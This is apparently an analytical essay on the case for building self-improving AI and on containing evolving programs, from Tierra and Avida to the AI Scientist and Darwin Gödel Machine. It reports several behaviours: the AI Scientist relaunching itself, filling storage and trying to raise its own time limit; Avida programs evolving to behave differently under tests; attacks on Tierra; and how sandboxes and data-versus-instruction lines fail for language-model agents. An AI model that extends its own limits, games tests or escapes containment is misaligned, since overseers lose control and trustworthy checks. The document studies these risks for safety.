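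None of these results has cured a disease or brought anyone clean water. That doesn't rule out such benefits, since Clune expects them from superintelligence and not from current systems, but the largest benefits on his list are still forecasts, as are the largest dangers. Bostrom points out that many new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. Making discoveries five years sooner would bring cures five years sooner only if discoveries are what hold medicine back. If trials are the bottleneck, self-improving AI would save less time and so justify less added risk.

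## The argument that self-improving AI will be built anyway

Weighing a faster path against a slower one assumes that someone can choose the slower one, and Clune doubts that humanity can. If others will build self-improving AI whatever he does, his staying out doesn't remove the risk, and he only has to show that his involvement improves the outcome. That is much easier to show than that the benefits outweigh the risks, so his argument depends heavily on whether others will in fact build it.

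### From "if" to "inevitable"

Clune gave this argument in 2019 as one of his reasons for publishing, but made it conditional on AI-GAs being the fastest path to general AI. As evidence, he briefly appealed to history, writing that he struggled "to think of powerful technologies humanity has not invented" soon after becoming able to.

Clune and two colleagues later built a system in which a language model programs new AI agents. They wrote that the continued development of self-improving AI "appears inevitable", without the earlier condition. They gave no argument for this, but noted that anyone with paid access to a language model could program such a search without expensive hardware. They also acknowledged that the method might speed up the arrival of general AI, but said the debate about advancing AI capabilities was beyond their scope.

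In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues made the weaker claim that self-improving systems will "inevitably become more capable", which they gave as a reason for discussing safety early. The claim is about how capable the systems will become, not whether any particular person should build them.

In his 2026 essay, Clune writes that "it's inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI". He concludes that the best thing he can do is work on making it safe, and he wants the brightest people, "especially those who care about AI safety", to do the same. In 2019 he had used inevitability as a reason to tell people about the technology, but in the essay he uses it as a reason to build it, without offering new evidence that it is inevitable.

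### Socher's case against a pause

Richard Socher, who runs Recursive and co-founded it with Clune and others, argues that nobody could stop the technology. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports three objections he made onstage in December 2026. He said that a pause everyone signed would be "self-serving to the folks currently at the very top of the race" because it would keep them there, that other countries won't slow down until they are ahead, and that a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance.

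The first objection is about who gains from a pause. A pause could favour the leading companies and still give everyone time to make AI safer. Socher's company, a challenger, also benefits if there is no pause, so both sides' motives are open to suspicion.

The evidence for the second is better. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the slowdown proposals of September 2026 a "Cold War tactic". Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that Donald Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the expert Connor Martin thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

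But a hostile reaction to proposals from American companies doesn't reveal how China would answer a serious offer from the American government. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, suggests that the United States pause AI research first, to buy time and show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would give up some of its lead, but China's response would test Socher's claim.

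The third objection is hard to reconcile with another remark Socher made at the same event. He dismissed stories about runaway robot factories because factories need supplies, and said of self-improving AI that "you still need compute, you still need to feed it". If that's right, inspectors could monitor chips and data centres without monitoring ordinary people. The objection is stronger for small projects. Recursive has released Flint, an open-source coding model that Socher said people can run on their laptops, and no inspector at a data centre would notice someone using such a model to improve an agent's code. So governments could probably limit the largest training runs without a police state, but they would struggle to ban every self-improving agent.

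### Three premises

The argument for joining needs three premises:

1. Somebody will build self-improving AI even if this person doesn't.
2. This person's involvement makes the result safer.
3. It doesn't speed up the technology by enough to cancel that gain.

Clune supports the second with the automated searches that find weaknesses in AI models. These searches do contribute to safety, but his examples date from 2024 and 2025, earlier in the founders' careers. This suggests that researchers can do such work without a company whose goal is self-improving superintelligence.

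Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, isn't an advocate of AI-GAs, but he gives a fuller version of the same reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He argues that a careful company can reduce the risk from the whole industry because competitors copy its practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

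Amodei also addresses the third premise. He concedes that this strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but not everyone agrees. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is a public statement against the company.

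| Text or speaker | Someone will build it | Joining makes it safer | Joining adds little speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clune's 2019 proposal | Brief appeal to history | Asks for precautions, gives no argument | Silent, and asks for faster progress |
| Clune's paper on programs that design agents | Asserts it, notes how easy the method is | Hopes to inspire safety research | Admits possible acceleration, sets it aside |
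| Zhang and colleagues | Assert only that systems will improve | Suggest aiming self-improvement at safety | Silent |
| Clune's 2026 essay | Asserts it | Cites searches that find failures | Silent |
| Socher | Cites foreign rivals and the difficulty of a ban | Says that developers set the rewards | Silent in the reported remarks |
| Amodei | Cites authoritarian states | Says that rivals copy good practices | Concedes the problem, appeals to Anthropic's record |

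### Technologies that people held back

The first premise is too strong as a general claim about history. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, and many countries forbid it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and most states have since joined a 1972 treaty that bans them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

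Restraint has also failed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although scientists broadly agreed that nobody should attempt this yet. When American biologists called for a halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, the halt lasted only until they had agreed on safety rules.

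Restraint has tended to succeed with technologies that offer little advantage over the alternatives. Few people need cloning to have children, and generals found biological weapons unreliable on the battlefield. Self-improving AI could bring huge commercial and military advantages, so nuclear weapons, which the United States built as soon as it could, are a closer comparison. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the arms treaties of the Cold War. Still, the superpowers negotiated those treaties despite deeply distrusting each other.

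Clune's difficulty in thinking of examples isn't strong evidence either. People remember inventions much more easily than things nobody built. People are also tempted to say of any unbuilt technology that humanity was never capable of it, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute.

Even if self-improving AI will eventually be built, that does not mean it must be built soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thinks that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also writes that developers must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", which implies that they could still choose not to.

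The history of the atomic bomb is also a warning about the argument "better us than others". Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wasn't close. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

### How expecting a race can start one

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to examine the argument that someone else will do it anyway. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to whoever does it and nothing to the other, and each project causes expected damage $r$ to both. If the damage from two projects adds up, there are three cases:

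- With $r$ below ½, both start, and both are better off than if neither had.
- With $r$ between ½ and 1, each does better by starting whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At $r=¾$, each loses ½.
- With $r$ above 1, starting hurts the developer more than it helps, so neither should start even if the other does.

Conitzer then supposes that a second developer adds no further damage, because self-improving AI is either catastrophic or harmless no matter how many people build it. If $r$ is above 1, two outcomes are now stable, one where neither developer starts and one where both do. Neither wants to start alone, but a developer who expects the other to start might as well join in, since any damage will happen anyway. Conitzer compares the developers to neighbours in a two-flat house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light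 candles if they lived there alone, but if the neighbour is already lighting them, one more candle adds no danger.

This second version is closest to Clune's argument, and a small extension shows how much work the word "inevitable" does. Let $q$ be the probability that the other developer starts. Starting gives a payoff of $1-r$, and holding back gives $-qr$ on average, so starting is better only if

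$$q>1-\frac{1}{r}.$$

At $r=1.5$, a developer should start if the chance $q$ that the other will start is more than one in three. At $r=10$, $q$ has to exceed 90%. The more dangerous the technology, the more certain a developer has to be that the other will start, so "it will probably happen" isn't enough to justify building a very dangerous one. But if $q$ is exactly 1, starting is always better, however dangerous the technology. Calling the outcome inevitable can also help bring it about, because a prominent researcher who does so gives others a reason to raise their estimates of $q$.

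Anthropic's conduct fits the idea that developers would wait longer if others had to wait too. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Fourteen days is certainly too short to change much, but the longer wait Amodei proposes for everyone suggests that a binding rule could achieve much more than one company's restraint.

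Having more than two developers makes restraint harder. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the one who takes it is likely to be whoever most overestimates its value. Suppose that 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful project is worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

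$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Real laboratories read the same papers, so their mistakes aren't independent, but the problem remains. This problem supports the first premise because it explains why somebody may well build the technology even if most developers judge it too dangerous. It should also make whoever goes ahead less sure of their own judgement. Clune's decision to publish in 2019 despite the objections he had heard is a good example, because a single author could make that decision for everyone.

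### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers discussed this kind of reasoning long before it was applied to AI. Glover (1975) examined several versions in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a summary for students, gives the example of someone who wishes nobody worked on chemical weapons but thinks turning down a laboratory job would be pointless because another person would take it. Glover expected most people not to take the excuse very seriously in such cases, but he thought anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to dispute.

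Bernard Williams described an even closer case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job researching them and learns that if he refuses, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Clune's argument has the same structure, with a safety-minded AI researcher in George's place. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for other people's. Someone who agrees with Williams could accept all three premises and still refuse to build self-improving AI.

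Objections based on consequences are more useful here, because Clune argues from consequences. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes the general problem. If an act makes no difference, a theory that judges acts only by their results seems unable to condemn it, even when many such acts together do great harm. In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits rob 100 villagers who each have 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, every bandit has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably affected anyone. Glover's answer was that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the total harm.

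The same reasoning applies to the third premise. If 100 researchers each bring self-improving AI forward by three days, together they bring it forward by about ten months. None of them can dismiss their contribution just because three days is too short to notice.

They could still say that replacements would have done the same work just as quickly. That may be true of an average programmer, but it's hard to believe of the founders of a company that raised $650 million. If leading researchers were easy to replace, companies wouldn't compete so hard for them. Amodei's method of spreading good practices depends on that competition.

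Refusing can also influence other people. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence. TechRadar reported that several chief executives began calling for a slowdown afterwards. Other events that summer had also alarmed the executives, including cyberattacks by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The resignation may therefore not have been the main cause, but it drew far more attention than one employee's departure normally would.

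Accepting the excuse in public has the opposite effect. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) includes the worry that people would use such arguments to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. A reckless developer can repeat Clune's reasoning word for word, since almost everyone thinks they are more careful than their competitors.

### Influence and speed

In 2019, Clune called for much more investment in AI-GAs. This doesn't strictly contradict the claim that they were inevitable, because he could believe they would come eventually and still want them sooner. But then inevitability can't excuse the added risk of their arriving sooner, because he could influence the timing.

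Clune's own description of the field made AI-GAs sound far from inevitable. He was highly uncertain about which path would reach general AI first, and thought the necessary computing power might not arrive in time for it to be AI-GAs. He also told researchers that the field was uncrowded, which made joining it more attractive. But each new person in an uncrowded field can make a large difference to how fast it advances, and this weakens the case that joining was harmless.

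The case for joining is much stronger in 2026. Conitzer lists Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as other companies in the area, and the largest laboratories are interested too. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. One more company may add little to that pace. If everyone who worries about safety stays away, all the decisions will be left to the people who worry about it least. The company's staff can also study dangers in systems that outsiders never see, and show regulators which safeguards are practical.

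The second and third premises are in tension. If Recursive is right that open-ended self-improvement is the fastest path to superintelligence, the company is hastening its arrival. If Recursive is wrong, another company will probably build superintelligence first, and Recursive will have much less influence over how safe it is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company has a 10% chance of building the system that matters most, and would make that system 20 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe. On average, its involvement reduces the risk by 2 points. If each extra year of preparation would also reduce the risk by 2 points, the company cancels its whole contribution by bringing the technology forward by one year. If a year of preparation would reduce the risk by 4 points, six months is enough. The company can't easily solve this by raising its 10% chance, since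 that usually means moving faster.

A company that expects others to build self-improving AI could help make their systems safer instead of building its own. Its researchers could publish methods that find failures and withhold those that make the search faster. Researchers do sometimes withhold ideas. In 2019, Clune held back some for generating training environments because his team was still working on them. Researchers could also evaluate other companies' systems, work on safety at a university or campaign for an agreement to slow down. In his 2026 essay, Clune justifies building self-improving AI on the grounds that someone will build it, but he doesn't explain why these options are worse.

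Better evidence could settle some of this:

- For the first premise, independent groups would have to reach the same results within a few months of each other, or governments would have to turn down a serious offer of a slowdown that each side could verify.
- For the second, outside inspectors could compare a company's safeguards with its rivals' and check whether the rivals later adopted them. It would also count if the company held back a profitable system after a failed test.
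- For the third, inspectors with access to internal records could estimate how many months the company's methods had saved, both for itself and for everyone who copied them.

People who join on these grounds could also commit in advance to leaving if the evidence goes against them, as Rotblat left when the German bomb turned out not to exist. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Clune promises to prioritise safety, but doesn't name any finding that would make him stop.

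## Keeping evolving programs contained, from Tierra onward

Careful builders can make self-improving AI safer only if they can stop an experiment from affecting anything outside it. Researchers in artificial life, who try to create lifelike processes in software, faced this problem decades ago. Their best-known case is Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that the biologist Thomas Ray first ran in January 1990. Ecoffet and colleagues cite it as a typical system for open-ended evolution. Tierra's containment was better thought out than most of the safeguards advocates of AI-GAs have proposed since, but it worked for reasons that mostly don't apply to systems that write ordinary code.

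Ray's first plan was cruder. As Levy reported in *Artificial life* (1992), he meant to let programs evolve in the memory of an isolated personal computer, labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. A careless or malicious person could still have copied the programs to another machine. The Internet Worm, a self-copying program a student released in November 1988, had already shown how fast such code could spread. Ray's programs might have been worse, because selection would favour the mutants that were hardest to remove. The artificial-life researchers Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that he run them inside a simulated computer instead.

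### How Tierra worked

Ray (1991) described this virtual computer in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Its memory, which he called the soup, usually held 60,000 instructions. Its language had only 32 instructions, each encoded in five bits, so every five-bit pattern was a legal instruction. Each program had its own virtual processor, and the processors took turns running for short slices of time.

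Ray wrote one program by hand, the 80-instruction "ancestor". In a little over 800 steps, it located its beginning and end, copied itself into a new block of memory and divided, which gave the copy its own processor. Once the soup was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, usually the oldest, although programs that made errors reached the front of the queue sooner. Random changes came from flipped bits, copying mistakes and instructions that occasionally gave slightly wrong results. The system did not score the programs, but those that copied themselves quickly and avoided deletion became common.

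Parasites emerged because of the way Tierran programs find code. In most machine languages, a jump instruction gives a numerical address. In Tierra it gives a short pattern, and the processor continues from the nearest complementary pattern, even if that pattern is inside another program. During the first run, a mutant of 45 instructions began to spread. It was too short to contain all the code for copying itself, so it used a neighbour's copying code.

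Hosts then evolved a defence that made parasites lose track of their own size and location, and the parasites evolved a way to recover this information. Hyper-parasites evolved later. They diverted the parasites' processor time to themselves and had driven them extinct by about 550 million instructions into the run. Ray told Levy that this defence had seemed "ironclad". But the hyper-parasites came to depend on each other to reproduce, and a 27-instruction cheat evolved that exploited their cooperation. Ray had expected to spend years getting any evolution out of the system, but he never had to write a second program.

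### Why an escaped copy would be only data

Ray couldn't have predicted any of this in detail, and his containment argument didn't require him to. It depends on facts about the computer, whatever the programs turn into:

1. A processor acts on a string of bytes only if it treats them as instructions.
2. Tierran bytes are instructions only for the virtual computer, which nobody has ever built in hardware.
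3. On a real computer, a Tierran program is therefore "nothing but data". Someone who copies it to another machine no more sets it running than someone who copies a text file.
4. The simulator, which does run on the real machine, doesn't mutate or copy itself. It performs only the actions that Ray wrote into it.

This meets most of the report's tests. Ray warned specifically that evolving machine code might turn into viruses or worms that are hard to eradicate because they keep changing. He built his safeguard into the software, so an outsider could read the simulator's code and check what it allowed.

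Ray also gave up very little by using this safeguard, because he had two other reasons to use a virtual computer: he could move the experiment to new hardware, and he could design a language that tolerates mutation. He thought real machine code was so brittle that almost any random change would break a program. The virtual computer therefore made evolution easier as well as containing it. Developers of coding agents give up more, because isolation usually makes their systems less useful.

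The argument's weak point is the simulator. If it failed to check an address properly, a Tierran program might be able to write to the real computer's memory. Random mutation is quite a good way to find such mistakes, and software testers feed programs random input for the same reason.

### A nature reserve on volunteers' computers

By 1995 Ray wanted a larger environment for Tierra, because on a single computer a short program that copied itself quickly always beat a more complicated one. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) suggested spreading Tierra over thousands of volunteers' machines, where it would use only spare processor time. Spare time would vary by place and hour, so programs that could sense conditions and move would have an advantage. Some might migrate around the planet to stay on the night side, where users were asleep.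 Ray hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, when complex animals appeared relatively suddenly.

Network Tierra extended the virtual computer to a virtual network. Programs could send messages and their own code, but only to other Tierra servers, and the simulator handled every transfer. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, a program could suggest any network address, but the server replaced it with the closest match among the participating machines. Programs couldn't reach the disk or any memory outside the soup.

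Ray compared this to email. He wrote that people are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, yet the messages they send cause no problems on the network "because they are just data". This was a poor example even then, because data is harmless only if the software that receives it handles it safely. The Internet Worm had already spread partly through a flaw in sendmail, a widely used mail program.

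He also wrote that the programs would be unable to sense the presence of real machines. But the plan was to let them sense how much processor time each server had available, which depended on what its owner was doing, so the design would let information about people into the simulation.

#### The objections and Ray's answers

Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project. He discussed it with Ray and others at a workshop, which Ray described in the *1995 Tierra Workshop Report*. Everyone there agreed that the programs could not realistically escape and run wild on the internet. Shimomura raised two other problems.

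The first was hijacking. A large Tierra network would be an enormous general-purpose computer, and someone might want to use it for other work, such as breaking codes. An attacker could design a program that out-competed the wild programs while doing the attacker's calculations. Ray replied that domesticated organisms don't survive in the wild. The extra calculations would make a program reproduce more slowly, so selection would eliminate either the program or the calculations. Some participants weren't convinced. Ray then pointed out an easier attack, in which fake servers flood the network with new copies faster than selection can remove them. Everybody agreed this would work, and the group suggested building tools to detect it.

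The second problem was privacy, because the speed readings that helped programs choose a destination could also reveal when a volunteer was at the keyboard. The workshop's answer was to tell volunteers about both risks and let them decide.

Manor Askenazi, a participant in the project, later tried the hijacking attack. Ray reported in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (1996) that Askenazi built fast copiers designed to wipe out the wild programs and then kill themselves, leaving room for slower programs that did useful work. The attack hadn't succeeded by June 1996 because the copiers evolved to stop killing themselves before the takeover was complete.

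This supports Ray's answer, but it also shows a weakness in some safeguards. If selection removes a self-destruct routine that an attacker wrote, it will also tend to remove one that a safety engineer wrote, along with any other restraint that makes a program reproduce less. Safeguards therefore have to be in a part of the system that the search can't alter. In Tierra that part was the simulator. For an agent that rewrites its own code, it has to be outside the code the agent can edit.

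The review was less thorough than the proposal implied. Ray had written that the review would ensure the experiment was safe. He then borrowed computers from several institutions so that Shimomura could test a live network, but Shimomura didn't want to do so during the workshop, according to Ray's *A network experiment* (1995). At the workshop, Shimomura had only a general understanding of how Tierra worked. He told the participants that testing what a system does is a separate step from working out what it should do. They reached their unanimous verdict on escape by reasoning about the design, before Shimomura, the main reviewer, had tried to break the system.

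#### What happened on the network

Ray's team ran trials from 1996, eventually on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe, and reported no escapes. However, when the team first switched mutation on, in May 1996, the simulator soon crashed with segmentation violations, which occur when a program tries to use memory that the operating system hasn't allowed it. The mutants had used new instructions that nobody had tested properly. A crash is far from an escape, but it shows that evolving programs can make a trusted simulator do things its designers didn't intend.

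Most of the trouble came through the channel the programs were allowed to use. Each could request fresh information from another server about that server's speed. The ancestor did so only when its information was old, but mutations in the code that checked the information's age made some programs send requests far more often. Early in a run, this traffic grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The team made each request take ten times as much processor time, which created selection pressure for fewer requests.

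On 14 February 1997, the team received a complaint that Tierra was causing "packet storms" that congested the network, and it went back to testing on its own machines. The team traced one cause to a bug in the simulator. A burst of messages could permanently stop a server from receiving anything. The next periodic mass extinction then left the server running random code, because no programs could arrive from other servers to repopulate it. About one in 64 of the random instructions sent a request to another server, and the flood could last 24 hours. The team fixed the bug and removed that instruction. In a larger test that August, Tierra still accounted for as much as half of all the traffic at some sites, which the team called unacceptable.

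Ray foresaw this danger and promised in his proposal to put hard limits on each program's communication, to stop mutants from "spewing to the net". This was sensible, but it didn't prevent the congestion, partly because faults in the simulator contributed to it as much as the mutants did.

In late 1996, two volunteers asked the team to remove Tierra from their machines. The team suspected the volunteers had noticed their processors running at full load, and decided to make the software "more stealthy". One change was considerate: Tierra now slept for 20 minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. But the workshop had wanted users to make an informed choice, and hiding a program from them makes that harder.

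The scientific results were mixed. Early populations kept losing their ability to sense the network, because programs that migrated at random did better. In a later run, programs with separate reproductive and sensory parts survived a long period of evolution. Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues conclude in *WebAL Comes of Age* that over five years the project never achieved its aim of evolving more kinds of specialised parts. The containment was therefore never tested on the complex, capable programs that Ray had hoped for.

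Clune and Stanley co-authored that review, which quotes Langton's 1990 warning that artificial life could have "devastating consequences in the real world" if researchers let it escape into computer networks or the biosphere. Clune therefore had both the warning and a worked example of containment available when he wrote his 2019 proposal, in which he asked scientists to take precautions but did not describe any.

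### Avida and programs that arise from random code

Avida, a later system, follows the same basic design. Its programs run on virtual processors and copy themselves into new memory, but they can get extra running time by performing calculations that the researchers reward. Ray's argument applies to Avida with little change, since its programs can't run directly on a real processor either. Ray lists Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, among the participants in the 1995 workshop.

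An Avida experiment exposed a different weakness, in the tests for deciding which programs to keep. Ofria wanted to prevent programs from evolving to reproduce faster, so the system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in their 2018 collection of anecdotes, the programs had evolved not to reproduce when they received inputs that appeared only in the test. Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, and the programs then evolved to perform the calculations that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so that some of them passed by luck. The programs stayed inside Avida, but the test would have misled anyone who used it to decide which ones were safe to release.

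Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes. In each round of its main experiment, the computer randomly paired 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it again, so programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Nothing rewarded copying, yet self-copying programs took over in about 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. The initial bytes rarely explained a takeover by already containing a self-copying program, since only three of 1,000 runs had been taken over after 128 rounds. Takeovers were also about as common without mutation.

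The experiments more relevant to containment used the instruction sets of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. Ray had thought the danger of viruses might be moot, because real machine code might be too brittle to support significant evolution. But on an emulated Z80, random 16-byte programs gave rise to self-copiers that wrote to their neighbours in a roundabout way, and later to more robust ones that used the chip's block-copy instructions. On the 8080, a repeating two-byte pattern was enough for self-copying.

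This weakens Ray's reassurance but doesn't overturn it. These programs do little except copy themselves, and both chips date from the 1970s. Also, in a language with a single instruction, no self-copier arose by chance even after billions of executions, and the shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write was 60 bytes long.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't discuss containment. Their main language has no input or output, and in the Z80 experiment any address outside the joined pair's 32 bytes wraps around to one inside them. These restrictions are probably enough for such small programs. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the experiments also rely on a fixed interpreter, the same protection that Ray's non-evolving simulator provided. Tierra's instruction set was meaningless to real computers, but a Z80 program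 isn't "nothing but data" on a real Z80, so containment in the Z80 experiment depends on the emulator's limits.

### Where the premises fail

Ray's argument has three main premises: the programs' instructions mean nothing outside the simulation, the programs have no useful channel to the outside, and nobody takes the results out and uses them.

Ray planned to break the third premise himself. In the "Harvest Time" section of his proposal, people capture promising programs, breed them and sell them. Before sale, the programs would lose the ability to reproduce and mutate. But developers might translate them into code that runs directly on customers' computers, which would also break the first premise. He expected the most obvious use to be as "autonomous network agents", which would need a channel to the outside. All three protections would then be gone, and safety would depend on inspecting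 the product. Ray thought buyers wouldn't need to verify the code, just as someone who raises a puppy as a guard dog checks how it behaves and not how its brain is wired. The Avida programs that stopped reproducing during tests are a good reason to doubt that checking behavior is enough.

Recent self-improving systems don't meet these premises even at the start. A coding agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine is useful because it writes ordinary programs, and a copy that left the experiment could run on almost any computer. Ray started with programs that could do nothing outside the soup and added a few abilities one by one. Developers can still put a coding agent in a sandbox, but they then have to block whatever is dangerous in software that can do almost anything, and each permission they forget to remove is a possible way out.

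Many of these agents also depend on language models that run on a company's servers, so they need an outside connection. Limiting that connection to one address, much as Network Tierra did, is well worth doing, but the messages can still be harmful. A language model can treat any text it reads as an instruction, including text that its developer meant it only to summarise. Ray's argument depended on a firm line between data and instructions, which doesn't exist for such a model.

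People are the hardest channel to close. A system that produces advice, research papers or useful code affects the world whenever somebody acts on its output, even if its sandbox is perfect and it has no intention of affecting anything outside. Ray's list of useful products of evolution includes corn, which farmers planted across the world because it fed them, and tobacco, which spread just as widely although it kills many of the people who use it. If users choose which programs to copy, selection will favour programs that appeal to them, whether or not those programs are good for them.

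In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents had acted outside their test environments. Developers can draw partial remedies from Ray's design, such as keeping the monitoring software where the agent can't edit it, giving the agent only the connections it needs, and limiting how much traffic it can send. They can also have a person read any code before it leaves the sandbox, though this gets harder as the amount of code grows. None of these measures gives as much assurance as running Tierra on a single computer did, because a stolen copy was useless without the simulator.

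## Incidents and safeguards reported in experiments

Several research teams have built agents that write and run ordinary code, and some of their papers report what went wrong. These reports are short and come from the people who built the systems, but they describe actual events, whereas the warnings of 2019 and 2020 were mostly forecasts.

### The AI Scientist's changes to its own run

The AI Scientist takes a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. The first version, from 2024, starts with a template of working code that trains a standard algorithm. A language model proposes research ideas, searches the academic database Semantic Scholar and drops ideas too close to published work. It then edits the template to run its experiments, keeps notes in the style of a lab journal and writes the paper section by section. An automated reviewer scores the result. A later version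 by Yamada and colleagues needs no template. It writes its own starting code and tries many variations in four stages, carrying the best result of each stage into the next.

According to *The AI Scientist*, the original code had "minimal direct sandboxing", and several runs went wrong:

- In one run, the system added a command that relaunched its own experiment. The number of running processes grew out of control until a person stepped in.
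- In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.
- It occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

A careless student could have made most of these mistakes, and nobody outside the project was hurt. The edits to the time limit are the most informative, because the limit was a safeguard that the system could try to change like any other line of code. The lack of guardrails also had benefits. For instance, in every run that produced a paper, the system had fixed one recurring error without help.

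The developers advised users to run the system in a container (a sealed-off software environment), block internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limit storage. Users can follow this advice, and other people can check the settings. A storage limit would have kept the saved models from piling up, but the developers' own code mostly lacked these precautions.

A later account makes the precautions sound stronger. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, including this one. Clune and Cong Lu worked on both papers. The newer paper describes the AI Scientist as running in a "controlled sandbox" with a two-hour limit, which the system tried to raise to four hours. Both accounts could be true if the team ran poorly protected code inside an outer container, but given what happened, that container can't have limited processes or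 storage very tightly. The newer paper omits the terabyte of saved models.

### Programs that write agents and training worlds

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a fixed "meta agent" that writes other agents. It only has to write one function, which takes a task and returns an answer, inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines. The meta agent checks each design twice for novelty, tests it on sample tasks and gets up to five attempts to fix errors. It then adds the design to an archive that it consults when writing the next one.

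The reported precautions were to run the generated code in isolation, inspect it by hand and warn users about the risks. Inspection was realistic at this scale, since the search on one set of visual puzzles ran for 25 iterations and a person could have read every agent. Hu and colleagues also argued that agents written as code are easier to understand than neural networks, which helps with safety. That advantage shrinks as the programs grow in number and length. Outsiders also can't tell from the released code whether anyone inspected the agents before they ran.

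OMNI-EPIC, a follow-up to *OMNI* that Clune also co-wrote, generates training environments instead of agents. A language model writes code for a simulated world and for the reward a robot gets in it. The robot can't leave the simulator, just as POET's walkers couldn't, but the generated code runs on a real computer, so OMNI-EPIC needs much the same isolation as a coding agent.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

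The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite themselves. It starts with one simple agent, made of a language model, a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files and the code that connects them. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's earlier tests and proposes one improvement.
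3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. Agents that do well get more tasks, up to 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. Its agents had learned to replace specific lines instead of overwriting whole files, make several attempts at a task, and have a second model choose the best one.

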